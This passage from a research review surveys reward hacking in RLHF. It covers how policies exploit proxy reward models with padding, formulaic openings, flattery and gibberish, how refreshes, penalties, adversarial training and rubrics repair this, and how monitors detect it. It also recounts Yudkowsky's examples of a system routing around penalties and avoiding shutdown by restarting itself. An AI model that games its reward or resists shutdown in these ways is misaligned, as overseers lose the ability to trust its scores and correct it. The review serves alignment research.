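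The starting policy also mattered. The safest method was to restart each round from the original policy and train it against the latest reward model, as Bai and colleagues had done. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round did worst. They overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with newer reward models. Prolonged training had made their outputs too uniform. Reinforcement learning strengthens the better of the answers that a policy tries, so a policy that keeps giving much the same answer learns little, however accurate the reward model is.

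Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies. Performance improved steadily, and larger reward models helped, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

This supports part of the case for rollback in the discussion of FAR.AI's post, where one participant feared that ordinary correction would leave the effects of an exploit in the policy. In these runs, repairing the reward model did not repair the policy. The damage was a loss of variety, though, not the hidden resistance to training that he had in mind. Restarting also has a drawback, because each round has to repeat the previous round's progress. Only the reward model's larger stock of judgments carries over, so the policy can go only as far as one round of training takes it.

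The results do not rule out continuing from a policy whose gold score has not yet started to fall. In the formula for k refreshes, each round starts where the last one stopped, and the best result comes from changing the reward model just as the gold score peaks. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the peak had passed.

### Stopping in time and explaining the judgment

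In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a policy against a proxy until an expert's scores began to fall, then collected new feedback from the expert, updated the proxy and continued training. They tracked overoptimization closely so that they could stop early, because they also found it difficult to reverse. Ye was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Benton worked at Anthropic, but the paper describes a research experiment, not how Anthropic trains its products.

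The research concerned tasks where experts can judge the work well but have time to judge very little of it. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for research projects in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each piece a written assessment and a score. The proxy was a copy of the weaker model with instructions for grading.

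Ye and Benton measured how far each policy could improve if the expert scored every output during training. This took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the expert's score by 39 points for the stories, which were scored on a scale up to 100, and by 18 points for the research plans. They then measured how much of this gain they could recover with methods that used fewer expert judgments. Without correction, training against the proxy led to overoptimization within a few hundred steps.

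| Change to the proxy | Qwen3-8B, short stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's assessments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

A strong language model wrote the new instructions, in the form of a marking guide, after reading some of the policy's outputs and the expert's and proxy's assessments of them. The researchers chose the guides that agreed best with the expert and trained the policy 50 steps at a time, with the expert scoring about 100 outputs after each round. Most of the expert's work went into these checks and into choosing between guides. The first guide helped Qwen3-8B, but later ones added little. Once the policy had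 trained against the proxy, even a new guide based on fresh feedback usually did not restore the proxy's original agreement with the expert. For Haiku, new instructions worked no better than leaving the proxy unchanged.

Fine-tuning the proxy's parameters worked much better than changing its instructions. Every 250 to 800 training steps, depending on the setting, the researchers collected the expert's assessments of current outputs and trained the proxy to reproduce them. The fine-tuned proxies remained reliable for longer, so the researchers no longer had to watch for overoptimization before each update. Qwen3-8B recovered the whole gain when the proxy began with 20,000 assessments and received another 10,000 per round. With 3,000 at first and 1,500 per round, it recovered about 80 per cent, partly because training became unstable in later rounds. Haiku recovered the whole gain with a schedule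 of that smaller size.

The written assessments were essential. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy only the expert's scores, even with as many examples as in the largest setting, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh sharply improved the proxy's agreement with the expert on current outputs, but the agreement soon declined. A proxy that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. This may be because a comment such as "the ending repeats the opening" applies to many stories, whereas a score of 62 doesn't identify what was wrong. If so, the number of refreshes developers need depends on how much the proxy can learn from each judgment.

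The researchers tried having the expert review the outputs on which the proxy's own grades varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved on random selection when they updated the proxy's instructions.

These results are encouraging for correction because fine-tuning matched direct supervision by the expert with far fewer judgments. But they come from only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and runs that differed only in random seed could vary considerably. The 100 per cent mark is also the level where the researchers stopped direct training because its outputs were becoming too uniform.

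### Refitting without new judgments

Some policies change too fast for weekly refreshes. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator and a reward model that scored its unfinished, compressed frames before they became visible video. Scoring at this stage saves computation, but it lets the generator exploit the reward model's weaknesses directly. With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by the hundredth, while the reward stayed high.

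Su and colleagues' method, CORE, trains the reward model for ten small steps before each training step of the generator. This training uses the generator's latest videos and an existing set of real videos, which has a better and a worse example for each prompt. The reward model learns to score the better real video above both the worse one and the generator's, without anyone judging the new videos.

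Constantly refitting the reward model was not enough by itself. In simpler versions, where the generator was always trained toward a fixed high score, the share of videos with noticeable motion rose from 68 per cent to between 84 and 90 per cent, then fell below 20 per cent. The generator had started to produce almost still images, which score well on consistency between frames, so several quality scores rose as the videos got worse.

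CORE adds restraints that tie the generator to real videos. The generator gains nothing from scoring higher than the matching real video, and one term keeps its outputs close to that video in the features that the reward model uses. Another term, which the simpler versions also had, keeps training it to reproduce real footage. With all of these in place, Su and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the videos had noticeable motion and that the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 for the original generator to 84.1. However, the appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same stage of training, and their averages work out at 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original. Each variant also trained the generator for only 100 steps from a shared starting point. The evidence that the restraints prevent a rapid collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the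 videos.

CORE is fast because it uses no new preference judgments, and a complete run took about two hours on four graphics processors. But the lack of new judgments also limits what it can correct. The reward model learns to score the generator's latest videos below good real ones, but it gets no information about which of the generated videos people would prefer. If the generator filmed a scene better than the real example, it would earn no extra reward.

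### A judge that cannot be misled

In the simulations, the corrections come from the same source that defines success. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label every batch and to measure the final policy. Its labels were correct by definition, and they couldn't drift as a human judge's might through fatigue or a growing preference for a familiar style. Christiano and colleagues' comparison of early and continuous feedback likewise relied on the game's true score. These experiments test whether a reward model can keep matching a judge's ratings as the policy changes, but they can't show whether the ratings themselves would stay accurate.

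Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. Refreshing cannot correct a mismatch between the recorded judgments and what people want, because every new batch comes from the same source. Experiments with human judges do not entirely avoid this problem. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained on crowdworkers' preferences and then measured success by asking crowdworkers which policy they preferred.

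Ye and Benton's expert, Claude, was less consistent than a gold reward model, and its scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points out of 100. This variation averages out over many stories, but a consistent weakness in the grading would not. If Qwen3-8B had found a kind of story that Claude overrated, the proxy would have learned to overrate it too, and the higher scores would have counted as recovered performance.

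## Does training on discovered exploits remove them or move them?

Retraining the proxy on exploited cases targets known failures, whereas an ordinary refresh uses whatever the policy happens to produce. The discussion of FAR.AI's post left open how broadly such a repair generalizes. Exploits should become scarcer if each repair fixes a whole family of them, but the policy will move on to another exploit if the repair fixes only the one it was trained on.

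### The nearest unblocked strategy

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that exploits move. Suppose a system rates X as its best option, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The system may well choose the most similar option that the penalty does not cover, because whatever made X score well probably makes that option score well too.

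His example is a system that maximizes human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans research into a new one. Several rounds later, after it has considered paying people to administer heroin and advertising the drug to the public, it goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

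The argument has three preconditions. The system must search for whatever best meets some criterion. Its options must be too numerous and varied for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, if the centre square is banned, no other square plays almost the same role. Finally, the designers must be unable to state the target exactly, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win. RLHF seems to meet all three preconditions, since it searches an enormous space of possible texts for high scores from an approximate reward model.

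Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple fixes make it reappear somewhere else. Yudkowsky traces this to two causes. First, some behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so a system that loses points for deleting its shutdown function may instead write a program that restarts it after a shutdown. Second, human values have many independent parts, so correcting a system's errors about one part doesn't fix its errors about the others.

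Yudkowsky contrasts this with subjects that have a simple core, where learning some of the material brings the rest with it, which he calls correlated coverage. A system that could prove several famous theorems unaided could probably prove others without separate training for each. Early AI researchers did not get this kind of coverage when they tried to write programs that would infer a burglar from a ringing alarm, unless there had just been an earthquake. Their logic did not suit the problem, so they added one special case after another. Causal models later captured the whole pattern compactly. Yudkowsky takes endless special cases as a sign that a method lacks the right structure, and he expects that anything developers had to patch to get working will break once the system becomes much more capable.

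### The rival prediction

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post about the same problem, thought this underrates the people who write the patches. In the commenter's view, people who maintain chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches and to recognise when they should fix the model instead.

Another critic, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, agreed that maximizing an objective minus some improvised penalty was "totally doomed". He concluded that sensible developers would not build such systems and would instead look for designs that do not maximize an explicit objective. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would turn out to maximize something too, once someone worked out the details.

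A more hopeful prediction is that the reward model will learn a category of exploit from labelled failures, because reward models generalize from examples. Each repair would then also cover exploits that nobody has found yet, and the next exploit would be harder to find.

Both predictions imply that the repaired exploit will become rarer, so developers can't tell which is right from its disappearance. To find out, they have to optimize from the start against the repaired proxy, searching at least as hard as before, and measure the target independently. If repairs generalize, exploits should take longer to find after each repair, and the target should improve for longer before it declines. If exploits only move, new ones should turn up about as quickly as the old ones did, and often close to the old ones. This test covers only part of Yudkowsky's argument, because he expects the problem to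 return when the system's abilities grow, and most experiments use a policy of roughly constant ability.

### Penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using discovered exploits. The first, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a changing list of penalties. They trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. At each step, the language model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

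Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 of the latest responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the existing penalties. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since the reward model already discourages the rest. It can add at most one penalty each time, and only for a flaw it found in responses to at least two prompts. A second check rejects any proposal that overlaps with an existing penalty.

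Accepted penalties enter a buffer, and each stays there until none of the sampled responses triggers it. A smaller and faster model, the judge, checks every response against the whole buffer. The reward for response y to prompt x at training step t is then

rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and hⱼ is 1 if the response triggers penalty j and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the penalties in the buffer at that step, and λ, the weight of each penalty, was 0.5. A response that scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties gets a reward of −0.1, less than a response that scores 0.3 and triggers none.

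A penalty for a flaw has to be introduced while some responses are still free of it, because the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the 16 responses to the same prompt. If all 16 share the flaw, the penalty lowers every reward equally and the comparison stays the same.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
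| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Short stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Language models graded both benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. With the reward model alone, the proxy score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. The penalties reduced this fall but did not eliminate it.

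Counselling improved late in training, but about half of the gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, natural and unformulaic communication, which many of the penalties directly addressed. Clinical accuracy improved by only 0.19 points.

Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The proposer found 20 flaws in counselling over the whole run. At the end of training, replies showed more than four of these on average without penalties and fewer than two with them. Rarer flaws disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

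The order of the penalties looks much like Yudkowsky's account. At step 25, the proposer penalized counselling replies that padded a simple activity with scientific explanation. Later penalties covered explaining the clinical mechanism behind an exercise (step 57), giving a short lecture on a symptom (step 102), explaining why a technique works (step 162) and opening a proposal with an explanatory narrative (step 177). In the stories, the padding was first extra scenes, then repeated confrontations, drawn-out epilogues and finally chains of revelations. But the proposer may have described one persistent habit in several ways that passed the overlap check, so the list does not prove that the policy changed its methods.

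### Retraining the reward model on the known exploits

The second approach used the same discoveries for a one-off repair. Baldo and colleagues took responses from the counselling run and built about 15,000 new preference pairs. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

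When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the new reward model alone, the benchmark score rose and then fell again while the proxy score kept climbing. Evolving penalties improved the results with this reward model too. In that run the proposer found 15 flaws, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20.

At least six of the 15 closely match the old ones, though. They include asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before asking a question, offering a menu of options and over-explaining the clinical rationale. So some of the exploits the repair targeted came back, and new ones appeared as well. One of the new flaws was extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." Many of the original penalties concerned long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short ones too strongly.

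The new reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. So the extra pairs had not made it worse at ordinary comparisons, but the test does not measure how well it had learned to reject the known exploits. If it had learned this poorly, better training might have helped more. The drop from 20 flaws to 15 could mean that fewer flaws were left to find, but with one run of each kind it could also be chance.

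This result counts against repairing a reward model once and then optimizing against it as before. The developers had a list of exploits from a complete training run and 50% more data, but the list could not include exploits that a new policy would find after the repair. Developers can address those exploits by writing penalties during training, without retraining the reward model and starting the policy again.

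However, the comparison does not isolate timing, because Dynalize also uses a separate judge to apply explicit rules, which may work better than adding examples to a reward model's training data. A fairer test of timing would give the judge all 20 penalties at the first step and never update them. The experiment also did not try several rounds of retraining, so it is not evidence against the repeated refreshes that Wolf and colleagues studied.

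Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on one task at a time, with similar examples throughout. Their method can't prevent an exploit before it appears in the policy's outputs, and checking every response takes extra computation. Four of the five authors work at the health company Sword Health, and the counselling experiments used a private set of conversations and a proprietary reward model. Three of the five also helped create the counselling benchmark. The language model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and graded the benchmark conversations, although two other models produced the same ranking as graders.

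### Attacking the reward model before training the policy

Developers can look for exploits before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate model to attack a reward model. The attacker learned to write responses that the target scored above its average for the prompt but a second reward model scored as low as possible.

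The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring response was the worse one in 79 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model.

In further experiments with smaller reward models, the researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. A policy trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model.

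This is good evidence that repairs can generalize, because the benefit extended from the attacker's outputs to ordinary policy training. But other exploits may remain, since the result shows only that one method of attack could no longer find any. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the method can miss a bad response that both reward models overrate. Training on more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. In simulations with a gold reward model, the policy's peak score rose only slightly, and most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

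The kind of exploit may explain why this repair did better than the one in the counselling experiment. Gibberish is bad in any response, so a reward model can learn a general rule against it. A counsellor's question that offers two options may be good once and tiresome only as a habit, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time gets little information about how often the policy asks such questions in other replies. Baldo and colleagues also trained on simulated conversations with up to four replies from the policy, so that the reward model received the earlier replies too. The benchmark score still fell when they used the reward model alone, and some of the same flaws appeared.

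### Rubrics that change with the policy

Other developers replace or supplement the reward model with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model uses to grade each response. A fixed rubric is a proxy too, and a policy can satisfy its wording without doing good work.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the grading criteria throughout training. The policy is an eight-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long, referenced answers. At each step, a language model compares several answers to the same question and adds positive criteria for strengths that the existing criteria miss and negative ones for exploits. For example, copying sources word for word can raise the score for accurate citation, and a negative criterion can suppress the copying. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6,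 though this gain reflects the whole training method, not just the changing criteria.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared changing rubrics with fixed ones. They derived new criteria from differences between the current policy's responses and those of a reference policy, and reported improvements of up to 8 per cent over training with fixed rubrics alone.

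Keeping the list short can let old exploits return. Shao and colleagues drop any added criterion on which all the current answers score the same, because it no longer helps to tell them apart. A successful penalty meets this condition once every answer avoids the exploit, and dropping it removes the deterrent. Dynalize has the same weakness. In the story experiment, a penalty for excessive length was added to the buffer at step 25, later dropped out, and had to be added again at step 45. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a permanent record of past evaluations and consults it when revising the rubric, which might make such relapses easier to recognise.

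Some methods don't target exploits one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't optimize for one fixed set. Nobody has to identify an exploit first or write a negative criterion for every known failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, which complements measures taken during training.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial examples

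*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) followed repeated repair for much longer, using models that decide whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model but not other people. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the examples so far. They ran 20 rounds, with about 550 new sentences in each. One comparison group wrote sentences without a model, and another wrote them against a model that never changed.

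For the first four rounds, training on sentences written without a model to fool gave the best results. By the end, the model trained on sentences written to fool its own successive versions made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Crowdworkers fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success against the unchanging model stayed roughly level. Their sentences grew more complex as the easy tricks stopped working.

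These findings favour the view that repairs generalize, at least within the ten paragraphs. The researchers stopped when performance began to level off, with the best model at 84.4 per cent accuracy and people at 93.2 per cent. On two existing tests with other material, the best model did no better than the one they had started with. People, not a policy in training, searched for the weaknesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fast a policy would find the remaining errors.

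### How well each prediction holds

The prediction that exploits move is most accurate when developers repair a reward model once and then apply the same optimization again. The counselling experiment comes close to what Yudkowsky described, except that the policy did not always shift to the nearest alternative. For example, it replaced long-winded replies with one-word replies, which are almost the opposite.

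The rival prediction is best supported in a narrow setting, where the paragraphs or the method of attack stay the same. In that setting, repairs made the next failure harder to find, which would not happen if they simply moved the exploits. But a falling rate of discovery doesn't necessarily mean that fewer exploits remain. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and its evaluator often adapt to each other until they share blind spots, in which case discoveries would stop while the exploits continued.

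None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's claim that patches fail when abilities grow. Wallace and colleagues found no improvement on new material, which is a warning, but the model's ability did not change in their study. A direct test would be to train a much more capable policy against a reward model that had been repaired against an earlier one, and measure how soon results on the target began to worsen.

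Continual correction can work even if exploits never run out, as long as each correction comes before the exploit spreads. In the counselling experiment, the habit of beginning with "Okay" at first grew just as it had without penalties, and it declined only after the proposer wrote a penalty that covered it.

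## How can developers tell that a reward model is no longer reliable?

Developers can correct a proxy only after they notice that it has gone wrong. They cannot tell from the proxy score, because it keeps rising during overoptimization. They therefore need a separate signal, ideally one that appears before the target starts to fall.

Developers check a reward model on one set of outputs, but training then shifts the policy toward different outputs, so they need a way to tell whether the reward model is still reliable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error that results from this shift decision-dependent, because optimization determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

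*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of two ordinary answers 49 per cent of the time and a bad one 2 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but scores the bad one highest because of a feature unrelated to quality. Higher reward therefore matches higher quality on most of the model's answers. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). If the bad answer scores 0.1 more than the better ordinary one and β is 0.02, the bad answer goes from about 25 times less likely than that answer to six times more likely.

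### Accuracy on old data

Developers can't tell whether a reward model is still reliable on the current policy's outputs by measuring how often it agrees with human choices on comparisons held back from its training. Those comparisons come from earlier policies, and a fixed reward model gets the same result on a fixed test set however far the policy moves.

Test accuracy also doesn't show which reward model will hold up best. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, fine-tuning five from each of five pretraining runs. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model had almost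 the same test accuracy as the original, but policies trained against the two developed partly different exploits.

The training loss is also a poor guide. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping RLHF runs early on shared computing platforms. A rule that stopped runs when their loss levelled off caught only 38.3 per cent of the overoptimized runs and stopped 24.7 per cent of the healthy ones. Loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and overoptimized runs. A rule based on an outside evaluation of the policy stopped only 1.5 per cent of healthy runs, and 98.3 per cent of the runs it stopped were overoptimized.

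### Distance from a trusted policy

KL divergence is the easiest warning signal to obtain because it needs no new judgments and developers can calculate it from sampled answers at every training step. A large value suggests that the policy has left the validated range.

It is hard to say how large a KL distance is too large, because the gold score peaks at different distances for different reward models and the scale depends on the training method. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, picking the best of 12,500 answers gave a KL divergence of about 8.4, while some reinforcement learning runs went beyond 150. The initial policy may also be the wrong reference point. After a refresh, it makes more sense to measure distance from the policies whose outputs evaluators have recently judged.

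An average can also hide a rare exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the overall KL divergence. Suppose a policy is unchanged on 99 per cent of prompts, but on the other 1 per cent it always gives a flattering answer that the initial model gave one time in a thousand. This adds only 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07, to the KL divergence.

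*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which gives much more weight to outputs that have become far more probable. To calculate it, developers divide each output's current probability by its probability under a base policy, subtract 1, and average the results over the current policy's outputs. In the flattery example, χ² is about 10.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If r is that correlation, they prove that

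true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25. If χ² is 16, the lower limit is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers could treat the point where the limit reaches zero as a warning.

This warning would come very early in most RLHF runs. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 has a χ² divergence of at least 22,000, so the proxy reward would have to rise by about 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The χ² divergence is easier to use as a penalty. In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94 with a χ² penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty. With no penalty, it fell to 9.16.

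For systems that act over many steps, a measure of distance from the base policy can miss harmful changes if it compares only actions. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulated insulin controller whose proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The policy learned to give slightly less insulin each time, so its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but patients' typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on changes in the controller's actions produced no improvement over the base policy. Training with a penalty on changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ in long conversations or when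 a model uses tools.

### A rule for stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) combine distance with the proxy score. They treat the proxy and the true reward as vectors and measure how much they differ by the angle between them, θ. When the angle is zero, the two rank all policies in the same order.

Developers first choose θ, the largest angle they consider possible between the proxy reward and the true reward. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the size of the change in the policy's occupancy measure, and they stop training when this rate falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop once the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate. Beyond that point, further training would lower at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, and that function might be the true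 reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops training when at least one possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising.

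The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the developers assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the angle from expert judgments. They also propose collecting more information about the true reward when the rule triggers a stop, then resuming training, which suits continual correction. This might recover some of the lost reward, though they explored it only briefly. Estimating occupancy measures for large systems also takes a lot of computation.

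### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Developers usually train them on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Their scores should be similar where the data are informative, so large differences on the policy's current outputs suggest that at least some of the models are unreliable there.

Coste and colleagues used this idea to make the reward more cautious. They trained five reward models and tried three ways of combining the scores:

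- the average of the scores
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty

If four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, the average is 3 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so the third method gives 1 when λ is 0.5. A policy that exploits only the fifth model therefore gains nothing under the second or third method.

The labels came from a gold reward model, and in some experiments the researchers deliberately made a quarter of them wrong. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging led to overoptimization if the labels contained errors, but neither cautious method did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of strength 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times stronger.

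In experiments with human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues checked every 2,000 training steps how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking of a policy's answers. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, which supports treating disagreement as a sign that reward models are becoming unreliable. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those that shared one, and ensembles of them produced better policies. But these ensembles cost far more because developers have to pretrain several models from scratch.

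Even the members of these ensembles shared errors. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In a summarization task, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

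Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may err in the same direction. Different kinds of labels may partly explain why the two studies differ. A consistent human preference for longer summaries pushes all the members towards the same feature, while random mistakes do not. Agreement among the members is therefore only weak evidence that the reward model is reliable, though disagreement is good evidence of a problem.

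Developers can look for shared errors with Wang and colleagues' Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a policy's outputs during training. For example, developers could turn a paragraph into a list without changing what it says. If the score jumps, the reward model is rewarding the format. However, developers can only test for features they have thought of.

### Fresh judgments on a sample

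The most direct check is to have trusted evaluators judge some of the policy's current outputs. This can reveal exploits that nobody expected, including those that fool a whole ensemble, unless the evaluators miss them too. The main limit is sample size. If an exploit appears in a fraction p of outputs, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of outputs with the exploit | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
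|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Finding no exploits in a sample of 100 outputs is only weak evidence that a reward model is still reliable. About 90 per cent of the time, a sample of that size would miss an exploit present in one output in a thousand, yet a system that gives a million answers a day would produce about a thousand cases daily. That miss rate assumes that evaluators recognise every case they see. If they recognise half, a sample of 100 reveals an exploit present in 1 per cent of outputs only 39 per cent of the time.

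Developers can improve their odds of finding an exploit by checking the outputs with the highest proxy scores. If an exploit appears in 0.1 per cent of all outputs but always scores in the top 1 per cent, then a tenth of those top outputs contain it, and a random sample of 100 of them is almost certain to include an example. Developers still need a random sample of all outputs to estimate how good the policy is on average.

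Detecting a gradual decline in quality also requires large samples. Suppose the evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If developers compare two independent samples of 100 outputs each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a decline of less than about 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Comparing the proxy with the expert

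Trusted scores are more informative when developers compare them with the proxy's scores for the same outputs. *Rubric Dropout* reports a run in which the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The proxy score then climbed to 72 per cent while the gold score fell, widening the gap from 29 to 44 percentage points. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. A rising proxy score with a flat or falling trusted score is a clearer warning than a gap alone, which is hard to interpret because the two scores may use different scales.

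Developers can also calculate the correlation between the two scores across current outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this correlation before and after optimization in five environments, including traffic control and RLHF. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy without restraint. Ye and Benton saw a similar decline after each refresh in their experiments with scores alone.

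However, the correlation can also fall just because the policy's answers have become more alike in quality. If quality and the reward model's errors start with equal variance, and the variance in quality then drops by three quarters, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45, even if the policy has found no exploit.

The correlation between the reward model's scores and trusted scores can stay high while quality falls. If every answer contains the same unnecessary padding, the reward model may overrate them all by the same amount and still rank them correctly. Developers therefore have to track the average trusted score as well. They also need enough outputs for a stable estimate, since an observed correlation of 0.5 in a sample of 100 is compatible with true values from about 0.34 to 0.63.

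### Signals inside the model

Several recent methods look for signs of exploits in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These methods could check every output without a person reading it.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work out what RLHF has taught a policy to pursue. They sample answers to the same prompts from the policy before and after RLHF, then train a new reward model to pick out the later policy's answer from a group that also contains four answers from the earlier policy. To succeed, it must learn what the later policy favours. In tests with five known reward models, the new models' scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores.

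Beigi and colleagues then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into simpler features, to calculate how much each feature contributes to each reconstructed score. They flag features whose contributions in a set of known exploits are at least two standard deviations above their usual levels. For answers that had grown too long, this identified 22 features, including ones for repetition and needless caveats.

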